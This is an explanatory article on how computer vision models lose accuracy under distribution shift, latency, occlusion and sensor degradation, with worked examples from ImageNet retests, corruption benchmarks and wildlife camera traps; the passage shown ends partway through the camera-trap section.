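# Robustness of computer vision to new, time-critical and uncertain conditions

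## How vision systems are trained and tested, and how use differs

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. Hospitals use it to read scans, ecologists to count animals, and carmakers to find people and vehicles on the road. A vision system's robustness is how accurate it stays when conditions differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it. Many systems score very well in tests but do much worse in use, partly because of how developers build and check them.

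### From pixels to answers

A computer represents a colour photograph as an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of colour channels (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three channels holds about 6.2 million numbers. A vision model is a mathematical function that takes such an array and returns a much smaller output. An image classifier returns a label for the whole picture, such as "bus". An object detector returns a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. A segmentation model returns a mask that marks the pixels belonging to an object. A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction, and answers in text, such as "a bus is blocking the cycle lane".

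Nobody writes the rule that turns pixels into "bus" by hand. The function contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets them. Developers collect images x and attach the right answer y to each. The model f computes a prediction f(x) for a small batch of images, a loss function ℓ converts the gap between prediction and right answer into a number, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes this number smaller. Over many batches the procedure lowers the average loss on the n training examples:

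average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Because the target is an average, scenes that are rare in the training set have little influence on the parameters. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026), for example, looks at night scenes in datasets used to predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. JAAD, one of the most common, has 3 night clips out of 347, and PIE has none. A model could get every night clip in JAAD wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy over the whole set.

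### What a test score is evidence of

A model can reach a low loss on its training images by memorising them, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will perform well on new images. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks the answer up. The program is perfect on the training set but can only guess the labels of new images. Developers therefore train on part of the data and measure errors on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

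Testing on held-out images works because they are a sample from a larger population of images. As the sample grows, its error rate approaches the population's, and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of images. By the textbook's calculation, 10,000 images are enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case. For a model that scores 95%, the same calculation gives a margin of under half a percentage point.

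However precise a test score is, it applies only to the population the test images came from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for reading a test score as an estimate of a model's expected error: the test data must be independent of the model, the test images must be independent draws from a single fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The source of the images determines that distribution, which may be limited to one camera model, one city or one summer. Adding a thousand photographs from the same summer narrows the margin of error around the score but gives no information about how the model performs in snow.

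A held-out set shares the gaps of the training set because both came from the same collection. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, Saenko gives the example of a pedestrian detector that learns from pictures of people on the sidewalk and could then fail on jaywalkers. Testing it on held-out pictures of people on the sidewalk would not reveal the fault. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on scenes from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned that texture, the kind of cue researchers call a shortcut.

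### Four ways for the images in use to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A held-out test assumes that three quantities are the same in use as they were in the collected data. P(x) is the probability of meeting a given image. P(y) is the frequency of each answer, such as the share of road users who are cyclists. P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the image, or loosely, the right answer for that image. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. According to the textbook, if the data in use could differ from the training data in any way, every image could stay the same while all the labels flipped, and no method could prepare for that.

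In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), differs between training and use, but the probability of each label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, street images are darker and noisier at night, but a pedestrian is still labeled as a pedestrian. One standard remedy is to weight each training image by the ratio of how often similar images occur in use to how often they occur in training. If night scenes make up 1% of the training set and 30% of the images in use, each night image gets a weight of 30. This method can't correct for night scenes when the training set has none, as with the PIE dataset.

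Label shift changes how often each class appears, P(y), but not what the class looks like. Suppose a model that sorts road users into pedestrians and cyclists is right about 95% of pedestrians and 80% of cyclists. In a city where 90% of these road users are pedestrians, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%. Takken and You cite a 2024 study of Amsterdam in which 34% of residents travelled by bicycle and 30% on foot. Travel shares are only a rough guide to what a camera records, but if the two groups appeared in that ratio, cyclists would be 53% of the model's cases and its accuracy would drop to 87%, even though cyclists looked the same as before. Accuracy would fall most on ambiguous images, because a distant figure that could be either is a pedestrian nine times in ten in the first city but less than half the time in Amsterdam.

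A developer can at least work out the new mix from the model's predictions. If p is the true share of pedestrians, the model should predict "pedestrian" with frequency 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p). If it does so 55% of the time, p is about 0.47, and the developer can correct for the change without labelling new images. The calculation holds only if each class looks the same as before and no new class has appeared.

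Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same image changes. In road scenes, this often happens because definitions differ. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, notes that the Caltech pedestrian dataset counts a seated person and a person walking through an enclosed corridor above the street as pedestrians, though neither is one in the usual traffic sense. A detector that learned Caltech's definition will be marked wrong on some of the same photographs under a stricter one. Neither reweighting nor counting fixes this, so someone has to supply new labels.

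A model may also encounter objects for which it has no label. A classifier whose only labels are car, bus, bicycle and pedestrian will assign one of those four to a horse-drawn carriage, however poor the fit. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes this case from covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same, and links it to out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs that are unlike the training data. Flagging is generally harder when the new object resembles a known class. For a model that knows motorcycles, a mobility scooter should be harder to flag than a horse-drawn carriage.

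Real changes usually involve more than one of these types. Night darkens the images and also changes who is out on the street. A move to another country can change how common each kind of object is, how the categories are defined and which vehicles appear, all at once. It is still useful to distinguish the types because they have different remedies.

### What a still-image test takes for granted

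Even if the distribution never shifted, a test on still photographs would rest on two more assumptions. The first is that the scene doesn't change while the model computes its answer. In the test, the model can take as long as it needs, and it is scored on whether its output matches the label of the photograph it was given. The second is that the image contains enough information for the model to answer.

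Latency is the time between the capture of an image and the system's answer. Published running times often cover only part of it. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports 30.1 milliseconds (ms) for its detector, tracker and decision logic, separately from the 50 to 100 ms that a typical USB camera needs to read out and deliver the frame. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports a mean end-to-end latency of about 250 ms on a robot boat that collects floating waste. A step that prepares the raw image and suppresses glare takes about 70% of that time.

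Delays in cars can be longer still. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 522 ms between perception and driving decision on a full-size automated vehicle running open-source software. That figure includes planning as well as vision, and 369 ms of it was spent passing data between programs. With a faster way of passing data, they put the total at 290 ms. A high frame rate does not remove the delay, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers a new one every 33 ms, and an answer that arrives after 300 ms describes a scene nine frames old.

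Occlusion is one of two conditions under which an image may lack the information a model needs. It occurs when one object hides all or part of another from the camera. Some pedestrian datasets record it. KAIST, one of the two that *Strip-Fusion* (2026) uses, labels each person's occlusion as none, partial or heavy. A person who is completely hidden will usually have no box in a still-image dataset, so a detector is not penalized for missing them.

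Sensor degradation is a loss of signal quality caused by dirt, water, glare, electronic noise or wear. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, note that camera sensors are especially prone to noise in low light, and the textbook mentions traffic-camera lenses that slowly deteriorate outdoors. Mild degradation is a form of covariate shift, since a person could still make out the scene and a better-trained model might too. When mud covers the lens, training cannot recover the lost information.

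### One detector, three changes

A detector might find 95% of the pedestrians in a large set of held-out daytime images. The same detector, installed in a car, might then have to work at night, at 50 km/h and with a latency of 300 ms, when a woman is about to step out from behind a parked van.

The assumption that images in use come from the same source as the test images does not hold at night, so accuracy at night has to be measured and cannot be calculated from the 95% figure. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, measured the change for two detectors trained on daytime images from European cities. They used the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at nine settings of the detector, from one false alarm per hundred images to one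 per image. On the benchmark's "Reasonable" subset of pedestrians, the first detector's miss rate rose from 4% by day to 11% at night, and the second's rose from 4% to 10%. On partly hidden people, the first detector's rate rose from 24% to 31% and the second's from 22% to 36%. If the imaginary detector's 5% rose in the same proportion as the first detector's 4%, it would miss about 14% at night, but the actual increase could be different.

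Much of that loss came from training. After further training on 4,000 real night images, the first detector's rate on the "Reasonable" subset fell from 11% to 7%. The kind of error that remains is also a problem for a car. *MobileOcc* (2025), a paper on a dataset for mobile robots, checked its detector's output by hand on 300 frames and found that the night-time errors were mostly missed people and seldom false alarms.

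The delay breaks the assumption that the scene stays still while the system processes an image. In 300 ms, a car at 50 km/h covers 4.2 metres, and a woman walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 40 centimetres. Even a detector with 100% accuracy on still images would therefore draw a box around a spot that she has largely left, as seen from a position that the car has also left.

The van violates the assumption that the image contains the information the detector needs. While the van hides her completely, no pixel in the frame shows her, so even the best possible detector could not detect her. Night-time training or a faster computer would not help. A second camera with a different view might help, as might driving more slowly past parked vans.

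The three also compound. If the woman comes into view one second before she enters the car's path, the car is 13.9 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes 13.8 metres at the car's speed, so a car that reacted at once would just stop short of her. With the 300 ms delay, it needs 18 metres and reaches her at about 27 km/h. If the detector needs a few more frames to find her in the dark, the car reaches her at a higher speed. The 95% is still a correct measurement of how the detector performs on daytime photographs, but it doesn't reflect any of these effects.

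These conditions arise naturally. Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image or object to fool a model, are a separate field of study.

Each of the ten cases below challenges at least one of these assumptions and has a detailed public record. The records are published experiments for the benchmarks and methods, field studies for the clinics, and accident or regulatory files for the cars. The cases range from still photographs to vehicles in traffic and include remedies as well as failures. Failures are overrepresented among well-documented cases because investigators examine crashes but not uneventful drives, so these cases are better evidence of how vision systems fail than of how often they do.

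## ImageNet retested with new and damaged photographs

Researchers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for more than a decade to train and compare image classifiers. The standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and thrones. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes the usual test set, which has another 50,000 images. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which its first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its five highest-ranked choices.

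The way ImageNet's creators chose its pictures matters a great deal. According to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), they collected candidate pictures for each class from image search engines, including the photo site Flickr. They showed each picture to several paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers picked the pictures that showed the class, and the creators kept those that a convincing majority had picked. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it for its class. For "throne", a picture of an ornate armchair might get 60%, and one of a king sitting on his throne close to 100%.

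Many groups had tuned their models on the same 50,000 ImageNet images, so ImageNet was an obvious place to check whether a held-out score carries over to other images. Two groups published such checks in 2019, one using new photographs and the other using damaged versions of the old ones.

### A second test set from the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and copied the original labelling instructions. At least ten workers viewed each grid of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a given class. Every grid included at least six original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for old and new photographs with the same workers.

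They then sampled new pictures for each class to match the selection frequencies of the original ones. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. Ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes gave a set of 10,000, now known as ImageNetV2. They also checked the pictures by hand and removed any with a wrong label.

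All the models did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's turn to deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell by six points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. The first-placed model came third on the new set, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line described the relationship well:

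new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 70% on the original set would score 57.5% on the new one, a drop of 12.5 points. A model that scores 80% would score 68.6%, a slightly smaller drop of 11.4 points.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier of skill s has accuracy Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, classifiers of skill 1 and 0.5 score 76% and 64% on a test with mean difficulty 0, and 64% and 50% on a test with mean difficulty 0.5. Both lose more than ten points but keep their order. This holds only if all classifiers find roughly the same images hard, and the model is presented as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

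### Why the scores fell

Chance is too small an effect to explain the difference in accuracy, because a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one percentage point, as calculated in the previous section.

A more worrying possibility was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing settings that raised the score on the same 50,000 images, and some of the progress might have been specific to those images. If so, later models, which had been through more of this selection, should have gained little on new photographs. Instead, the slope was 1.11, meaning that each point gained on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new photographs by about the same amount. Nobody had the test set needed to rule it out, one sampled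 at the same time as the original and kept hidden.

Their preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
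| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs that most workers accepted, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so by that measure ImageNetV2 should have been no harder.

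Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to measurement noise. With only ten votes per picture, some mediocre pictures score well by luck. A photograph that 60% of all workers would select has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. The raw Flickr pool had many such photographs, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered most of them out. A Flickr picture with eight votes was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same score, so matching the two sets by votes put weaker pictures into the new one. When they measured again with 40 workers per picture, the average share of workers who selected an image was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

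Scoring rules also account for some of the drop. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet gives it only one label, so the other two answers count as errors. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have two or more valid labels. An earlier estimate, from a sample of 1,000 images per set, was 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for the original. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues rescored 315 models, taking as many of a model's top answers for each image as the image had valid labels, and the gap between the two test sets shrank substantially.

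These corrections can't be added up, because a cluttered picture may also be one that fewer workers select. Together they suggest that most of the drop in accuracy came from how people assembled and scored the new test, and that a few points are a real loss. Some real loss is plausible, because human accuracy was similar on both sets in an experiment cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

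### Damaging the old photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept the original test images and degraded them by program. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
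- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs on types of damage that were not in its training data.

A plain average of the error rates would give the most weight to the most destructive corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet. If E₁(c) to E₅(c) are a model's error rates on corruption c at the five severities, and A₁(c) to A₅(c) are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

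CE(c) = [E₁(c) + … + E₅(c)] / [A₁(c) + … + A₅(c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 37%, 46%, 57%, 68% and 77%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 68%, 76%, 84% and 92%. The model's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 285/380, or 75%. For ResNet-50, a widely used 2015 network, the published corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, with a mean of 76.7%.

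A model can have an mCE below 100 because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images, even if its accuracy falls just as much when images are damaged. A second measure therefore subtracts each model's error on undamaged images first. If the invented model has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet's is 44%, the damage adds 285 − 5 × 24 = 165 points of error to the model and 380 − 5 × 44 = 160 to AlexNet. The relative corruption error is the ratio of the two, 103%, so the damage affects the invented model slightly more than AlexNet. Among real models, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but about 77% as many on damaged ones, and they judged that relative robustness had barely changed between the two.

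The losses are large in absolute terms. ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of clean images right, but papers on test-time adaptation, in which a model changes during use, commonly report about 18% on ImageNet-C at the most severe level of damage. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 gets about 35% right on the four kinds of blur, averaged over all five levels.

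### Separating robustness from accuracy

Both retests raise a problem of interpretation. Better models do better on shifted images too, so a new training method may look robust when it has only made the model more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to tell the two apart. They plot many ordinary models by their accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, fit a line, and ask how far a given model lies above or below it:

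effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy the line predicts

Two invented models illustrate effective robustness, using Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2. Model A scores 76% on the original set and 67% on the new one. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2% on the new set, so A's effective robustness is +2.8 points. Model B scores 84% and 72%. The line predicts 73.0%, so B's effective robustness is −1.0 points. B is more accurate on both sets and would be the better choice for labelling either, but A's training is more interesting to anyone looking for a way to resist the shift.

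Taori and colleagues fit their line after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point matters more. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the errors. They also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test when a method is added to a model, because a method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both the original and shifted tests.

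They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature intended to make them robust. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets of unaltered photographs, most of those features gave little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger collections, and their gains were small. The best-known dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. But another model, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing. Models trained since then on web-scale collections of captioned images, such as CLIP, did considerably better and are discussed in their own section below.

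The same data gave the strongest support for the objection that robustness to synthetic damage, as measured by ImageNet-C, is a poor predictor of robustness to real change. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several models resisted noise and blur very well but showed no gain on the new photographs.

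### Accuracy on the line, and off it

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy so well, a developer could use ordinary test scores to choose the best model for other conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely this relationship holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. On ImageNetV2, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On satellite photographs from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, such a line explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, its training time or its amount of the same kind of training data changed both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the line.

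Their theoretical account treats an image as a signal plus random noise, with a shift that weakens the signal by a factor α and multiplies the noise by a factor γ. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve. With α/γ = 0.7, a model at 90% falls to about 82%, and one at 99% falls to about 95%. The approximation improves as images get more pixels. It requires that the shift has no special relation to what the models have learned and that the noise has the same pattern of variation as the original data.

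When the pattern does change, the line can fit poorly. Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise that was equally strong in every direction to the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The line then explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs.

The results are more troubling for Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images. Models are trained to detect tumours on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. This spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the ordinary test score was no help in choosing among them.

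Later work has found other exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data. Shortcuts can also reverse it. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) examined models that learn first from unlabelled pictures. They lost as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as Recht and colleagues had found for conventionally trained models, but their ranking changed considerably on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. Developers least need the relationship for small changes in the same kind of photograph, and it seems most reliable there.

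### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of the training images as well as the originals. A model trained on cars in many colours and textures is less likely to rely on any one colour or texture.

*AugMix* (2019) introduced a method that puts each image through several random chains of simple operations, such as shifting it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas one long chain can quickly ruin it. The method also adds a penalty to the loss when the model responds differently to altered copies of the same image. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, randomly changes the weights of a second neural network, such as one built for compression, and passes the image through it. The picture comes out strangely distorted but recognisable.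 Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested these methods on several kinds of shift. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A smaller set has 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when people uploaded them to Flickr. The storefront test uses pictures from France to test a model trained on Street View pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. The clothing test varies the size of the garments, how much of them is hidden and how far the picture is zoomed in.

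| Test | ResNet-50 alone | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Real blurry photographs, error | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| French storefronts, error | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | not reported |
| Clothing under new conditions, mean average precision (higher is better) | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 | not reported |

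The two methods together cut the error on renditions by more than ten points, with almost no increase in error on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They barely helped on the French storefronts. The plain model's error there was about double its 27.2% on North American storefronts, and DeepAugment raised it slightly. The gains on clothing were about what the models' better scores on familiar clothing pictures would predict.

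This partly answers the objection about synthetic damage. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs, and the models ranked similarly on both. But the gains were much smaller on the real photographs. Using AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but their own storefront results don't support so strong a claim.

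The dispute with Taori and colleagues is also fairly narrow, because the two groups mostly tested different changes. ImageNetV2 contains sharp, ordinary photographs, so resistance to blur helps little on it. When Taori and colleagues looked at ImageNet-R, they too found that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An ImageNet-C score is reasonable evidence of how well a model handles real blur, and probably other changes in texture and fine detail, but it is poor evidence of how well the model handles French architecture.

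### Graded, combined and paired tests

Recent benchmarks are designed to be closer to real conditions while still letting researchers control each change. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to produce 14 changes of weather and style. Unlike the noise filters of ImageNet-C, the generator can put snow on the ground and on the object. For each class and each change, they train a small set of extra weights, multiply them by a number s, and add them to the generator's own weights. Raising s turns a light dusting of snow into a heavy covering. They apply the extra weights only in the later steps of generation, so the object keeps its shape.

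A gradual scale makes it possible to record a failure point for each image, the smallest value of s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Two models with the same average may have very different failure points, with one failing in light snow and the other only in a blizzard. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the kind of change and its strength.

Image generators sometimes produce a picture that no longer shows the object. Dünkel and colleagues checked their automatic filter for such pictures against images that people had labelled. It removed 88% of the bad images but also 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter, which only compares the picture with a caption, discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those were hard to recognise, so discarding them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

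Real changes also tend to occur together, as with nightfall in the previous section. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built such combinations from datasets that record several attributes of each image. In one example, the training set has no purple backgrounds and contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, so colour alone identifies the shape. The test set mixes the colours across shapes and includes purple backgrounds. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets.

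Combined changes usually hurt performance more than single ones, but when one change was much harder than the others, it caused most of the drop and adding the easier ones made little difference. Simple augmentation did best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for distribution shift. Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one change tends to help with others, which seems to conflict with the storefront results. Part of the reason may be that many of their tests vary attributes such as colour, lighting and hairstyle, which augmentation can imitate more easily than the look of a street in another country.

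All the measures so far compare totals, which don't show how many individual results changed. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right before a change and 740 after it, it may have lost 60 correct answers and gained none, or lost 160 and gained 100. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) follows each image through the change and sorts it into one of five outcomes: still right, right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong with the same answer, or wrong with a different answer. The fall in accuracy is the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right.

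Even these counts are incomplete when a system acts only on confident answers. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of one class and a system that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Before the change, the model is right about both images, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Afterwards, it is right about one, at 0.6, and wrong about the other, at 0.8. If the model still gets the image that started at 0.9 right, the system has lost a correct answer that it used to accept. If the model now gets that image wrong, an accepted correct answer has become an accepted error, which is usually worse. In both cases, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and the five counts are the same.

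Their second experiment tested whether synthetic damage helps predict real failures. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had already rephotographed, on screens and as prints, under many lighting and camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images the model got right by how much confidence it kept in the correct class under nine synthetic corruptions. They then counted how many of the model's failures on the rephotographed images fell among the 20% ranked most at risk, where a random ranking would place about 20% of them. In mild conditions, the ranking by synthetic damage found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% for a ranking by the model's confidence in the undamaged image. Giving each image the synthetic results of another image from its class made the ranking worse, so the results contained information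 about individual photographs as well as about which classes are hard.

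## Wildlife cameras moved to new places

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one spot that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. One study may use hundreds, and sorting the pictures by hand takes so long that ecologists have turned to image classifiers. Camera traps also suit research on distribution shift because each one records the same background for months, so researchers can test a model against a new background while the species stay the same. In ImageNet, backgrounds vary within each class because the pictures come from many photographers in many places.

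### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest. The pictures show 15 classes of animal, such as coyote and bobcat, or nothing at all. The researchers used ten locations for training, nine only for testing, and one to decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Alternating days avoided the change of season that a single cut-off date would have added to the test at familiar places.

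The classifier made roughly twice as many errors at the new locations, however the researchers presented the pictures:

| Input (empty frames left out) | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, any frame of a burst correct | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| Animal cropped out by hand-drawn box | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animal, any frame of a burst correct | 5.5% | 12.1% |

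Adding more training pictures from the same locations barely improved accuracy on cropped animals at new locations, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think label shift probably does not explain the drop in accuracy.

Detecting animals transferred to new locations much better than identifying them. One detector's mean average precision, which rewards finding animals without false alarms, fell from 77.1% to 70.2% at new locations. When researchers used its most confident detection for each whole burst of photos, the score fell only from 84.8% to 84.1%. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed using a general detector to find animals anywhere and a classifier trained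 on a smaller set of local pictures to identify them. Most current systems work this way.

### The same test with 323 cameras

A model might do better with more than ten training locations. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its camera-trap task, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras, covering 182 species. More than 200 of the cameras are in the training set.

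The main score is macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of the model's answers of that species that are right, and recall is the share of that species' pictures it labels correctly. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose a set has 990 images of deer and 10 of ocelots, and a model labels every image "deer". Its accuracy is 99%, but its macro F1 is about 50%, the average of 99.5% for deer and 0% for ocelots.

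A model trained in the ordinary way had a macro F1 of 47.0% on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0% on pictures from other cameras. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The move would therefore matter much more to an ecologist who studies rare species, for whom the score would fall by a third, than to one who counts common animals and would hardly notice it. New cameras also differ considerably from one another. On a separate group of unseen cameras, which Koh and colleagues used for choosing settings, the same model's accuracy was only 62.7%, partly because those cameras had fewer empty frames. A trial at a handful of new sites therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at the next one.

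### How the background becomes evidence

Each camera has its own background and its own mix of animals, so background and species are correlated in the training data. Suppose one training camera faces rock and photographs 90 coyotes and 10 bobcats, while another faces an oak and photographs 10 coyotes and 90 bobcats. A model could label 90% of these photos correctly using only the background, by answering "coyote" for rock and "bobcat" for oak.

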